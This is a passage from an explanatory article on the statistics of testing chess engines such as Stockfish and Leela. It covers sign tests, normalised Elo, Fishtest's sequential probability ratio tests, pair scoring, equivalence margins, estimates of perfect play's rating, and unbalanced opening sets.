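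Real engines can fall between the two cases. When both engines had six times as long to think, Stockfish 17 had a smaller Elo lead over Stockfish 14 but a higher ratio of game pairs won to game pairs lost. The second formula, applied to pairs, gives a requirement of about 16 pairs at the fast time control and 21 at the slow one, where each pair also took six times as long.

### Ten wins to nine

If two engines are equally strong and play each colour equally often, each decisive game is like the toss of a fair coin. The sign test uses only this fact. It leaves out the draws and calculates how often fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the decisive games did. With W wins and L losses, a good approximation to the lead in standard errors is

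z = (W − L) / √(W + L)

For 19 wins and 2 losses, z is 3.7, and the exact calculation gives the probability of about one in 4,500 mentioned earlier.

In February 2019, Stockfish won one of the best-known engine matches, the 100-game final of TCEC's 14th season, against Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network. Stockfish won 10 games, lost 9 and drew 81, for a score of 50.5 to 49.5. Under the sign test, the match provided no evidence about which engine was stronger, because 19 fair coin tosses can't split more evenly than 10–9. One engine would have needed to win at least 15 of the 19 decisive games to reach the usual 5% level.

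Two incidents were enough to decide the title. In game 65, Leela had a position that a database of solved endgames lists as won, but it didn't find the winning plan and drew. Under the previous season's rules for ending games early, Leela would have received the win. In game 66, the engines' evaluations were heading towards zero when the internet connection to the servers failed. The organisers restarted the game from the beginning, and Stockfish won. If Leela had won game 65 and drawn game 66, it would have won the title by the same margin as Stockfish did.

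Stockfish's lead corresponds to 3.5 Elo, with a standard error of 15. If that were the true gap and 81% of games were still drawn, a match would need about 15,000 games, or 150 finals, to have 80% power to detect it. Stockfish's developers similarly say that measuring Elo differences accurately at this level typically takes tens of thousands of games.

### Normalised Elo

The sample-size formula depends on δ and σ only through their ratio, δ/σ. Engine testers multiply this ratio by a constant to get normalised Elo:

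normalised Elo = (800 / ln 10) × (s − ½) / σ

The constant, about 347.4, makes normalised Elo agree with ordinary Elo for small gaps when there are no draws. With balanced openings and a draw rate of d, normalised Elo is roughly the ordinary Elo gap divided by √(1 − d). A gap of 5 normalised Elo is about 3.5 ordinary Elo at a draw rate of 50%, 2.2 at 80% and 1.1 at 95%.

The number of games is then

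N = (347.4 × z / normalised Elo)²

Detecting a difference of 10 normalised Elo with 80% power takes about 9,500 games, and detecting a difference of 1 takes about 950,000. The formula has no separate term for the draw rate because σ already includes it. This is why Fishtest, the Stockfish project's testing platform, sets its thresholds in normalised Elo. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, the expected length of a test then depends only on the thresholds, not on the draw rate or the opening book.

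Normalised Elo also helps testers choose between kinds of test. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* gives the computing time for a test as proportional to the length of a game divided by the square of the normalised Elo. A game at 60+0.6 takes about six times as long as one at 10+0.1. If the only aim is to detect a difference, the slower time control is worth using only if it raises the normalised Elo by a factor of at least about 2.4, the square root of six.

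Normalised Elo is less suitable for rating lists because it isn't additive across large gaps. Laskos, in *Problem with Normalized ELO for large ELO span*, played 105,000 games between six engines, 7,000 per pairing, with neighbouring engines roughly 200 Elo apart. Using the plain ratio δ/σ, without the constant, he got a total of 5.3 for the five steps from the strongest engine to the weakest, but 41.8 for the direct match between those two. Ordinary Elo gaps from the same games were close to additive.

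The direct figure is so high because the strongest engine won 6,996 of the 7,000 games and drew the other four. When one side wins almost every game, the results hardly vary, so σ approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit. This isn't a serious problem for small gaps. In another 24,000 games between three closely matched engines, Laskos found steps of 0.094 and 0.093, which add up to roughly the direct gap of 0.166. Each of the three measurements had a margin of error of 0.022. For large gaps, he found that the logarithm of one plus the ratio adds up much better.

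### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A match of fixed length wastes games if the engines are further apart in strength than expected, because the answer is clear long before the end. But testers can't simply stop as soon as the score looks significant. If they check for significance at the 5% level ten times at even intervals, the chance of wrongly finding a difference between two equal engines rises to about 19%, and it approaches 100% if they keep checking indefinitely.

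The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald proposed in 1944, lets testers check the results after every game. As *Almost optimal sequential tests of discrete composite hypotheses* (2012) recounts, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average if one of the two hypotheses being tested is exactly true.

The tester begins by choosing the two hypotheses. For most changes to Stockfish at the 10+0.1 time control, they are that the new version gains 0 normalised Elo and that it gains 2. As the games come in, Fishtest calculates how probable the results would be under each hypothesis and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio:

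LLR = ln( probability of the results if the gain is 2 / probability of the results if the gain is 0 )

This log-likelihood ratio starts at zero, rises when results fit the higher gain better, and falls when they fit the lower one better. The test stops when the ratio reaches either of two limits, which depend on the error rates the tester accepts. With a 5% chance of passing a change that gains 0 and a 5% chance of rejecting one that gains 2, the limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or ±2.94. At the upper limit, the results are 19 times as probable under the higher gain as under the lower.

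In a close match the calculation reduces to a simple formula. Let e₀ and e₁ be the two hypotheses in normalised Elo and ê the gain observed so far. Then

LLR ≈ N × (e₁ − e₀) × (ê − (e₀ + e₁)/2) / 347.4²

The log-likelihood ratio's sign depends on whether the observed gain is above or below the midpoint of the two hypotheses, and its size grows with the number of games.

A fixed-length match needs about 327,000 games to distinguish two hypotheses 2 normalised Elo apart with both error rates at 5%. The sequential test needs about 160,000 on average if either hypothesis is exactly true. It needs the most, about 262,000, when the true gain is midway between the two, because the likelihood ratio then has no tendency to move toward either hypothesis. With hypotheses of 0 and 2, a change with a true gain of 4 would pass after about 59,000 games. The figures for the sequential test are averages,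 and a single test can run far longer.

Wald's original test requires each hypothesis to specify the probability of every result, but a gain of 2 normalised Elo is compatible with many draw rates. Fishtest therefore uses a generalised version. For each hypothesis, it finds the result probabilities that best fit the games while still giving the specified gain, then compares how well the two sets fit. According to Stockfish's documentation, this version behaves like Wald's as the error rates approach zero.

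To detect a smaller improvement, a test needs hypotheses that are closer together, and therefore more games. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the usual choices as 0 and 10 for most engines, 0 and 5 for the top 200, and 0 and 3 for the top 30. If these values are in normalised Elo, the tests take worst-case averages of about 10,000, 42,000 and 116,000 games. Stockfish uses 0 and 2, which requires the most games, because its developers now find mainly small improvements.

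A change to Stockfish has to pass a test at 10+0.1 and then another at 60+0.6, where the hypotheses are 0.5 and 2.5. A change with no effect at either time control has at most a 5% chance of passing each stage, and at most a one-in-400 chance of passing both. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* asks contributors never to stop a standard test early, except to fix a critical bug near the start. It also generally limits an idea to four or five attempts. An idea with no effect would have up to a 23% chance of passing the first stage at least once in five independent attempts.

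A change can pass the first stage and fail the second. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) lists one that passed at the short time control after 134,144 games, with 34,960 wins and 34,471 losses. At the long time control, it failed after 75,360 games, with 19,423 wins, 19,519 losses and a log-likelihood ratio of −3.10.

### Scoring games in pairs

The variance used so far assumes that all games are independent, but the two games of a pair share an opening. If the opening favours White, an engine's expected score rises in the game it plays as White and falls in the other, and the two effects cancel in the pair's total. Calculating the error from individual games counts these swings as chance and so overestimates it.

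To avoid this, Fishtest counts how many pairs end with 0, ½, 1, 1½ and 2 points and calculates the variance from those five numbers. Statisticians call this a pentanomial model, and the version with separate wins, draws and losses a trinomial one. In a 2021 discussion, *Do you test engines with or without using a book?*, Michel Van den Bergh, who works on Fishtest's statistics, gave the variance per game between closely matched engines as

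σ² = (1 − d)/4 − b²

where b is the typical bias of the openings, measured as White's distance from a 50% score. Fishtest's book at the time had a bias of about 30 Elo, or 0.043 in score. At 80% draws, (1 − d)/4 is 0.05 and b² is 0.0018, so pairing saved 3.7% of the games. With an earlier book that had a bias of 90 Elo, it saved around 15%.

H. G. Muller doubted that the effect could be so large. He compared the opening's advantage with the ordinary variation in performance behind the Elo curve, about 280 Elo, and calculated that even a typical advantage of half a pawn should require only about 6% more games. But his comparison left out draws. At an 80% draw rate, the variance of a single game is a fifth of what it would be without draws, so the same opening bias accounts for five times as large a share of the variance.

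In *Error margins via resampling (jackknifing)*, Laskos estimated the error of match scores by repeatedly recalculating the result with one small block of games left out. His error estimates were smaller than the usual formula predicted. Van den Bergh pointed out that counts of the five possible pair scores would capture any correlation between the two games in a pair, as long as they were counted directly rather than calculated from the overall shares of wins, draws and losses. When Laskos tried this, the variance agreed with his estimates to within 3%. Pairing lowered the variance by 10–15% with balanced openings and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 with unbalanced ones.

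He then played four matches of 2,000 games between two versions of Stockfish.

| Starting positions | Wins | Losses | Draws | Elo gap | Standard error, single games | Standard error, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced openings | 291 | 178 | 1,531 | 19.7 | 3.67 | 3.35 |
| Unbalanced openings | 750 | 596 | 654 | 26.8 | 6.25 | 3.65 |
| Balanced endgames | 58 | 33 | 1,909 | 4.3 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
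| Unbalanced endgames | 693 | 563 | 744 | 22.6 | 6.03 | 2.96 |

The drawish matches have by far the smallest errors when each game is scored separately, as the formula for a fixed Elo gap predicts. Much of the apparent noise in the unbalanced matches came from the starting positions, and scoring games in pairs removed it.

Van den Bergh later repeated the measurement on Fishtest's own games and reported a 15% reduction (Van den Bergh and Laskos, 2019, *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*). He asked whether it came from biased openings or from similar engines playing similar games. Laskos had found a 12% reduction both between successive versions of Stockfish and between distant ones, which points to the openings. Similar play does matter in the extreme case where two identical copies each search a fixed number of positions per move. They play the same game twice, so every pair is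 tied and the variance is zero.

Using pairs can also understate the error when openings repeat. Laskos played four games from each opening and calculated the variance as though the two pairs were independent. The result was only 3% too low with a fixed thinking time, but too low by a factor of 1.8 with a fixed number of positions searched, where engines repeat themselves more.

A sequential test finishes sooner when the variance is smaller. *A SPRT implementation using pentanomial frequencies and a simulation tool* simulates a test with hypotheses of 0 and 10 Elo on an engine whose true gain is 10 Elo. When the games were scored in pairs, the test took 1,806 games on average and passed the engine 95.0% of the time, as designed. When they were scored singly, it took 2,186 games and passed the engine 97.0% of the time, so the extra games reduced the error rate below the 5% the test was designed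 for.

### A test of 400,470 games

A small change to Stockfish's search in April 2025 led to an unusually long test. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250426-1943* (2025) gives the result at the long time control as 102,068 wins, 101,012 losses and 197,390 draws. These are the pair counts:

| Points for the new version | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 201 | 43,207 | 112,347 | 44,295 | 185 |

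Over 400,470 games, the new version won 1,056 more than it lost. Half that margin, divided by the number of games, is 0.00132, so the new version scored 50.13%, a gain of about 0.9 Elo.

With 49.3% draws, the variance of a single game is 0.507/4, or 0.127. To calculate the variance from pairs, we take each pair's average score per game and square its distance from 0.5. The 386 pairs in the outer columns are 0.5 away and contribute 0.25 each. The 87,502 pairs with ½ or 1½ points are 0.25 away and contribute 0.0625 each. Pairs with one point contribute nothing. Dividing the total by 200,235 pairs gives 0.0278, and doubling this to convert from pairs to games gives a variance of 0.0556. Pairing therefore cuts the variance by 56%.

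Van den Bergh's formula gives an opening bias of 0.27 for a reduction that large, meaning the favoured colour scores about 77%.

The standard deviation is the square root of 0.0556, or 0.236. The gain in normalised Elo is 347.4 × 0.00132 / 0.236, or 1.94. The hypotheses were 0.5 and 2.5, with a midpoint of 1.5, so

LLR ≈ 400,470 × 2 × 0.443 / 347.4² = 2.94

This equals the upper limit, and the change passed. If Fishtest had scored each game separately and kept the same hypotheses, which are about 0.24 and 1.18 in ordinary Elo, the ratio would have been only 1.3 and the test would have continued.

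A fixed-length match would need about 570,000 games to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain if games are scored individually, or about 250,000 if they are scored in pairs. Detecting Stockfish 19's lead of up to 44 Elo over its predecessor would take only about 250 games at a 50% draw rate, even without pairing.

The test ran so long because the observed gain stayed close to the midpoint. Testing this one change took 588,360 games, including the tests at a shorter and a longer time control.

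### Why quick passes look like large gains

A sequential test is designed to decide between two hypotheses, and it gives a poor estimate of the gain when it stops. For hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5, setting the log-likelihood ratio to 2.94 and solving for the observed gain gives

ê = 1.5 + 178,000 / N

Every change that passes after the same number of games therefore gets almost the same estimate. At 400,470 games, the estimate is 1.9 normalised Elo. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) lists a change that passed with these hypotheses after 44,360 games, and its pair counts give an estimate of 5.5. That change may have passed sooner partly because its real gain was larger and partly because of luck, and the test can't separate the two.

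For this reason, estimates for successful changes are too high on average. Stockfish's developers say the estimates are unbiased only if failed changes are included. The total progress they measure in a separate fixed-length match is typically less than the sum of the gains reported for individual changes.

A pass doesn't always mean the new version scored better. When developers simplify the code, they only want to rule out a meaningful loss, so they use hypotheses of −1.75 and 0.25 normalised Elo. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) lists a simplification that passed at the short time control after 517,472 games, although it had won 133,271 and lost 133,575. Its estimated loss of 0.4 normalised Elo, or 0.2 ordinary Elo, was closer to the upper hypothesis than to the lower.

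The answer also holds only for the conditions tested. The change with the estimated gain of 5.5 normalised Elo was tested at a very long time control. In a separate match of 55,742 games at 10+0.1, it lost 1.5 Elo, with a margin of error of 1.5.

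## How large could the gap still be when almost every game is drawn?

A match with very few decisive games can put a tight limit on the Elo gap but almost no limit on the win–loss ratio. For example, after 1,000 straight draws, we can be fairly sure that the gap under those conditions is no more than about one Elo point, but one engine could still win a hundred games for every one it loses.

### A thousand draws

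If the true share of decisive games is p, the chance that 1,000 independent games all end in draws is (1 − p)^1000. It drops to 5% when p is 0.3%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.3%. For N straight draws, the limit is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The gap is largest if one engine wins all of those decisive games. It would then score 50.15%, a lead of 1.04 Elo. For N straight draws, the limit is roughly 1,040/N Elo.

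The match puts no limit on the win–loss ratio because it had no wins or losses. Another 9,000 draws would cut the largest possible Elo gap to a tenth of a point but still wouldn't limit the ratio.

In a bonus event of TCEC's 26th season, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero drew all 100 of their games. In the discussion *Chess is a Draw*, Jouni Uski concluded that both engines play perfectly from the opening position. By the rule of three, the result shows only that fewer than about 3% of such games would be decisive and that the gap is below about 10 Elo. If each engine lost 1% of the games, there would still be a 13% chance of 100 draws in a row.

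### Fifty-three wins and five losses

The match with 53 wins, 942 draws and 5 losses gives a lead of 17 Elo, with a 95% interval from 12 to 22. The observed win–loss ratio is 10.6. An approximate 95% interval for the logarithm of this ratio is

ln(W/L) ± 1.96 × √(1/W + 1/L)

Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio between 4.2 and 26.5. On the rating scale that excludes draws, the gap is estimated at 410 points but could be anywhere from about 250 to 570.

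Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the five losses, which contribute 1/5 to the sum under the square root, while the wins contribute 1/53. With so few losses, the upper end also depends on the method, and an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 34 instead of 26.5. To know the ratio to within a factor of 1.5 either way, we would need about 5,100 games with the same shares of wins, draws and losses.

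If one side never loses, the results put a lower limit on its win–loss ratio but no upper limit. *Truth From Zero?* (Regan, 2017) discusses AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish, which AlphaZero won with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a gap of 100 Elo points. By the rule of three, AlphaZero would lose at most about 10% of the decisive games in a longer match, so its win–loss ratio was at least about 9. That limit applies only to Stockfish as it was set up for the match, and critics objected to its settings, including a fixed minute for every move and too little memory for its 64 processor threads.

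### Why no significant difference doesn't mean equality

A match can show no significant difference because the engines are equal or because the match was too short. Stockfish's 10–9 win over Leela in the TCEC final, with 81 draws, was far from significant. But the 95% interval for the Elo gap runs from 26 points in Leela's favour to 33 in Stockfish's. The interval for Stockfish's win–loss ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.7, so either engine could have been more than twice as likely to win as to lose.

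To show that two engines are about equal, we have to reverse the burden of proof. An equivalence test begins with a margin M, the smallest gap that would matter, and then tests two hypotheses:

- The first engine is at least M points stronger.
- The second engine is at least M points stronger.

If we reject both the hypothesis that the gap is at least +M and the hypothesis that it is at most −M, each at the 5% level, we can conclude that the gap is smaller than M in either direction. This procedure, known as two one-sided tests, gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −M and +M. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

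For the TCEC final, the 90% interval is −21 to +28 Elo, so the match shows equivalence with a margin of 30 points but not with a margin of 20. In the match with 53 wins and 5 losses, the interval is 12 to 21. One engine is undoubtedly stronger, but the two are still equivalent with a margin of 25 because the difference between them is smaller than that.

### Choosing the margin

Testers should set the equivalence margin before they see the results, based on the decision that depends on the test. Someone who would switch engines only for a gain of 5 Elo could use 5. But as draws become more common, any fixed Elo margin gets easier to meet, whatever the engines' relative strength. At a 99% draw rate, an engine that wins every decisive game leads by only 3.5 Elo, so every pair of engines would count as equivalent under a margin of 5.

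A margin on the win–loss ratio avoids this. The next table shows how many games two equally strong engines would need for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test.

| Draw rate | Gap within 5 Elo | Win–loss ratio between 2/3 and 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41,000 | 210 |
| 50% | 21,000 | 420 |
| 80% | 8,300 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 2,100 | 4,200 |
| 99% | no real test | 21,000 |

The July 2026 comparison of Stockfish with a slightly modified copy passes on both scales, and the 90% interval for the ratio is 1.00 to 1.02. A thousand straight draws would pass with a margin of 2 Elo but could not pass with any margin on the ratio.

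Even a well-chosen margin applies only to the conditions of the match. H. G. Muller illustrated this with two invented players in *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*. Player A plays perfectly except for one move in 10,000, when it blunders away a piece. Player B gives up a hundredth of a pawn on every move but never blunders. From a safe, balanced position, B's small errors never add up to a loss, while A's blunders lose it about 10 games in 1,000, and the rest are drawn. From positions on the edge between a draw and a win, B's small errors decide games, and A wins by 742.5 to 257.5.

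Laskos replied that real engines hardly ever differ in this way. In his data, engines at different levels had error distributions of much the same shape, and the stronger engine's errors were smaller. Muller doubted that Laskos had enough data on the rare, large errors that decide drawish games, and he saw no guarantee that a new engine would fit the pattern. Muller's example is extreme, but it shows why a gap of 3.5 Elo in one setting places no limit on the gap in another.

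### When the prior decides

Bayesian methods combine the results with a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester thought likely before the match. The estimated gap can depend mostly on the prior when few games are decisive, while reasonable priors lead to similar estimates when many are.

In the same discussion, Ed Schröder proposed three matches, each with a score of 50.5% and no losses. His gut feeling was that the winner's lead should be about 10 Elo in the first, 50 in the second and 200 to 300 in the third. Laskos recalculated the Elo gaps using a prior that assumes the engines are close in strength, with a standard deviation equivalent to about 2.7 Elo. The last column gives the smallest win–loss ratio consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

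| Wins | Draws | Elo gap from the score | Elo gap with Laskos's prior | Smallest win–loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 990 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 33 |

The prior removes three quarters of the estimated gap in the first match but has little effect by the third. Schröder was right that the longer matches are much stronger evidence. They make us more certain that one engine is better and rule out more of the ratios close to even, but the expected score stays the same.

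Álvaro Begué, another participant, uses a prior of 60 imaginary wins and 60 imaginary losses, which he adds to the real ones. With draws left out, this gives Schröder's winner leads of 3, 27 and 170 points, fairly close to his guesses. But in the match with 53 wins and 5 losses, the 120 imaginary games outnumber the 58 real decisive games and reduce the ratio of wins to losses from 10.6 to 1.7. A hundred times as many real games, with the same proportion of wins and losses, would raise it to 9.6. The prior is sensible for small changes to one engine, where large differences are rare, but much too strong for two engines that could be far apart.

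Laskos also considered a slow match that had reached 4 wins, 69 draws and 1 loss after more than two weeks. With a uniform prior on the decisive games, the leader had an 89% chance of being the stronger engine. He then used a prior that assumed a lopsided win–loss ratio, which raised the chance to 97%, a result he called "pretty decisive". However, that prior is lopsided only in the leader's favour, so it gives the leader a 90% chance of being stronger before the first game. A prior that was equally lopsided in both directions would give about 91% after the match, hardly more than the uniform prior.

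### A ceiling that doesn't depend on the opponent

The limits so far apply to two engines that have played each other. To put a limit on how far ahead any opponent could be, we have to assume something about how often an engine can be beaten.

Suppose that an engine loses at most a share q of its games from a given starting position, whoever the opponent is. The opponent does best if it wins that share and draws the rest. With a draw rate of 1 − q, the earlier formula for the largest gap a match can show becomes

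400 × log10((1 + q) / (1 − q))

If q is 5%, no opponent can score above 52.5%, so the gap can't exceed 17 Elo. At 1% the limit is 3.5 Elo, and at 50% it is 191. Any games the engine wins make the actual gap smaller than these limits.

Regan has used a more cautious version of this argument for years. In the University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he calls a strategy "top-class" if it can expect at least 25% of the points against every possible opponent. It could lose half its games and draw the other half. He thinks it plausible that the best engines meet this standard with two hours a game plus 30 seconds a move. If Stockfish 17 does, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it.

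The engine must choose its moves partly at random. Otherwise, an opponent that knew its program could find one winning line in advance and repeat it in every game. In the comments on *Truth From Zero?*, Regan suggests tossing a coin when two moves have the same value. He claimed at the time that a randomised Stockfish 8 would score 10–15% against any strategy, and said that an opponent scoring over 90% against it would refute this.

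Converting scores to ratings also relies on Elo's rule that the expected score depends only on the rating difference, which Regan discusses in University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024). An opponent might score only 52.5% against Stockfish but beat weaker engines more often than Stockfish does. Its rating in the whole pool could then be more than 17 points above Stockfish's.

A participant in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, argues that results between engines really are lopsided in this way. From the normal starting position, an engine is much more likely to beat one rated 300 points below it than to lose to one rated 300 points above it. The participant suggests that a far stronger future engine might win only 2 of 1,000 games against today's Stockfish and draw the rest. That would be a lead of 0.7 Elo, and two wins would not be statistically significant.

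### Losses against opponents already tried

A tester can observe an engine's losses only against particular opponents. Fifty-nine games against one opponent without a loss are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the opponent wins less than 5% of the time. But existing engines are not a random sample of all possible opponents, so the same statistics can't show how often an engine nobody has built would win.

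Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports results from January 2026 in which a new version of Stockfish lost 1,358 of 27,000 fast games (5.0%). Its loss rate depended on the opponent, rising to 6.2% against Obsidian, 7.8% against PlentyChess and 8.5% against Reckless. All three are weaker than Stockfish overall, so a stronger opponent would probably win more often. A 5% limit on losses is therefore too low for these fast games, and Reckless's 8.5% alone would raise the ceiling on the gap from 17 to 30 Elo.

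The assumption looks more plausible when players have more time. Another participant in the Lichess discussion said that the only decisive games in one correspondence world championship final resulted from a player's death, though someone else pointed out that the earlier rounds still produced ordinary wins and losses. The finalists also use similar engines, so their draws can't show what would happen against an opponent that finds weaknesses differently.

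### Perfect players and players that set traps

In game theory, a perfect player never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. If chess is a draw, many first moves are probably perfect in this sense, and a perfect player has no reason to prefer the ones that are hard for the opponent to answer. A participant in *Perfect play* argues that such a player might usually draw with Stockfish. It could drift into positions that look bad to a human, find the only move that saves the draw, and never give Stockfish a difficult choice.

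Peter Gerdes, commenting on *Truth From Zero?*, concluded that perfect play and the highest possible Elo rating are different goals. A player maximises its rating by looking for the moves most likely to make an imperfect opponent go wrong. A player that knew exactly how Stockfish was set up could simulate the games in advance and choose one that it wins.

Suppose a player facing Stockfish has three possible moves. The first two keep the draw, but Stockfish loses 0.1% of games after the first and 5% after the second, and draws the rest. The third should lose, but the refutation is so hard to find that Stockfish wins only 10% of games, loses 30% and draws 60%. A perfect player may choose either of the first two moves, so it scores at most 52.5%. A player that sets traps chooses the third and scores 60%, a lead of 70 Elo over Stockfish, although a perfect opponent would beat it every time.

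The ceiling argument applies to any opponent, including one that sets traps, so draws against strong engines that play sound chess are weak evidence for it. Better evidence would come from games against an opponent trained specifically to beat the engine being tested.

### The rating of perfect chess

Regan first estimated a rating for perfect play from the size of players' mistakes. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, used the engine Rybka 3 to measure how much players lost by not choosing the best move. The average error, adjusted for the evaluation of the position, fell from 0.0883 for players rated 2,200 to 0.0572 for those rated 2,700. He fitted a straight line:

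rating = 3,571 − 15,413 × average error

With no error, the rating is 3,571. He supported this in *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), writing that if Viswanathan Anand, then rated 2,791, could draw two games in a hundred against a perfect player, that player's rating would never rise above 3,500. This limit follows from the official conversion table, which equates a 99% score with a 677-point rating advantage. Elo's formula gives 798 points, which would put the limit at 3,589. Nobody can check how often Anand would draw against a perfect player.

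Regan's estimates have moved with the engines.

| Year | Estimate for perfect play | Best engines, as Regan gave their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | under 3,600 | over 3,200 |
| 2015 | below 3,500 | above 3,200 |
| 2017 | 3,500–3,600 | 3,226 on TCEC's list |
| 2025 | 3,500–4,000 | over 3,600 |

The 2015 figure is from *Depth of Satisficing*. Engine ratings above 3,600 don't strictly refute the early estimates, because those estimates used the human rating scale and engine lists are anchored separately. But engines have used nearly all of the predicted room for improvement, and the newest range is wide enough to include most earlier guesses.

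Other measures give very different answers. In the 2016 discussion *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, Regan noted that top players choose the engine's preferred move in 57.5–60% of positions, and that this share rises by a little under 1.5 percentage points per 100 rating points. Extending that trend to 100% gives a rating above 5,000. He thought a lower target was fairer because engines agree with one another only about 75–80% of the time, but that target still gave a rating above 4,000.

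In his 2025 notes, Regan explains why such lines can't settle the question. Games from the second half of 2024 gave a rating of only 3,193 for zero error, which is below the ratings of existing engines. The engine that judged the moves ran at a strength of about 3,100 to 3,200, so zero measured error means only that an engine of that strength found no mistakes. He concludes that estimates above 3,100 from these data need other evidence.

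In the 2016 discussion, Laskos extrapolated from the shrinking gain that engines get each time their thinking time doubles. He estimated that perfect play would rate 4,400 to 4,800 on CCRL's rating list. This method avoids the problem of a weak judge, but it assumes the gains keep shrinking smoothly. One critic replied that a program able to search the whole game might make a sudden jump in strength. By contrast, a participant in *ELO rating* thought that perfect play would be less than 20 Elo stronger than Stockfish from the normal starting position at slow time controls.

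Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, predicts that no rating will ever exceed 4,000. He argues that chess is a draw and that a player rated around 4,000 could always reach one. If so, engines at that level would stop gaining on one another, but his argument gives no reason why this should happen at 4,000. Six months earlier, CCRL (2026) had rated Stockfish 18 at 4,103, with a margin of error of 12, in fast games of Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions.

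## Can the test be changed so that fewer games are drawn?

Testers can reduce draws by starting games from positions where one colour is close to winning. Each engine plays every position from both sides, so neither benefits from the bias. In one experiment, this cut draws between the same two engines from 94% of games to 56% and raised the Elo gap from 17 to 99. It also made the stronger engine's lead much easier to distinguish from luck. This matters more than the larger gap, because changing a test can widen Elo gaps without making it easier to tell which engine is stronger.

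### Starting near the border between a win and a draw

Small mistakes rarely change the result from a level position, but they can decide the game on the border between a win and a draw, because there the side with the advantage has to play accurately to win and the other side to draw.

Stockfish's win–draw–loss curves show roughly how large this effect is. Suppose a stronger engine's better play adds 0.1 to its evaluation. From a level position, this raises its expected score by about 0.3 percentage points. From +1.0, where White wins half the games and draws nearly all the others, it raises the score by 6 points. From +2.0, White wins almost every game anyway, so the gain is only 0.1 points. After the engines swap colours, the stronger one gains about as much again as Black by turning some losses into draws.

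Results also vary more near the border, which offsets part of the benefit. The next table accounts for both effects in games scored in pairs.

| Starting evaluation | Draw rate | Games needed, compared with +1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 19 times as many |
| +0.5 | 92% | 3.5 times |
| +0.75 | 78% | 1.4 times |
| +1.0 | 50% | the same |
| +1.25 | 22% | 1.4 times |
| +1.5 | 8% | 3.6 times |
| +2.0 | 0.7% | 38 times |

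This calculation is rough because it assumes that better play is worth the same amount in every position, and because its curves come from games between nearly identical versions of Stockfish. But it suggests that the best target is a draw rate of about 50%, and that missing it by a little requires few extra games.

### Stefan Pohl's experiment

The match used as an example above, with 53 wins, 942 draws and 5 losses, comes from a large comparison of opening sets in Stefan Pohl's *Anti Draw Openings*. Pohl had Stockfish 15 play KomodoDragon 3.1 at 3 minutes plus 1 second a move, with each engine on a single processor thread. For nearly every set, the engines played 1,000 games, playing each of 500 openings twice with colours reversed.

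Four of the sets were balanced. The others included "unbalanced human openings", which Pohl takes unaltered from a database of human games. For a later edition, described in his *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, he chose games between players rated at least 2,200 and cut them off after six or eight moves. He removed duplicates and positions where the queens were already off the board. KomodoDragon then evaluated the remaining 718,793 positions for ten seconds each, which took about 80 days, and Pohl sorted them by the size of White's advantage.

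He also tested artificial openings. In some, White is a pawn up, and in others Black has lost the right to castle. These are some of his results, from Stockfish's point of view:

| Starting positions | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gap | Lead in standard errors | Win–loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (Balsa) | 53 | 942 | 5 | 17 | 6.4 | 10.6 |
| Balanced (Feobos) | 146 | 827 | 27 | 42 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
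| Human openings, +0.90 to +0.99 | 359 | 560 | 81 | 99 | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Human openings, +1.10 to +1.19 | 420 | 419 | 161 | 92 | 11.4 | 2.6 |
| White a pawn up, +1.00 to +1.09 | 429 | 448 | 123 | 110 | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| Black cannot castle | 414 | 373 | 213 | 71 | 8.3 | 1.9 |

Pohl himself gives the gaps in the first and third rows as 16 and 100 Elo, because he rounds differently.

With the Balsa openings, the standard error of the score is 0.37 percentage points and Stockfish's lead over an even score is 2.4 points, or 6.4 standard errors. With the unbalanced human openings in the third row, the standard error rises to 0.95 points, but the lead rises to 13.9 points, or 14.6 standard errors. The number of games needed for a given certainty falls with the square of the lead measured in standard errors, so the unbalanced openings need about a fifth as many games.

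Balsa was the most drawish of the four balanced sets, and Feobos was the least. The unbalanced set needs fewer than half as many games as even Feobos.

These figures understate the benefit of unbalanced openings because they treat every game as independent. Scoring games in pairs lowers the variance much more with unbalanced openings than with balanced ones. If the reductions Laskos measured held here, the unbalanced set would need only about a tenth as many games as Balsa.

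### Why whole pairs should be compared

The win–loss ratio fell from 10.6 to 4.4 while the Elo gap grew. On the rating scale that leaves out draws, Stockfish's lead shrank from 410 points to 259. The pattern is real, because the ratio was above 5 for all four balanced sets and below 4.5 for every unbalanced one. This comparison alone would not establish it, since the balanced match had only five losses and chance could account for a drop this large.

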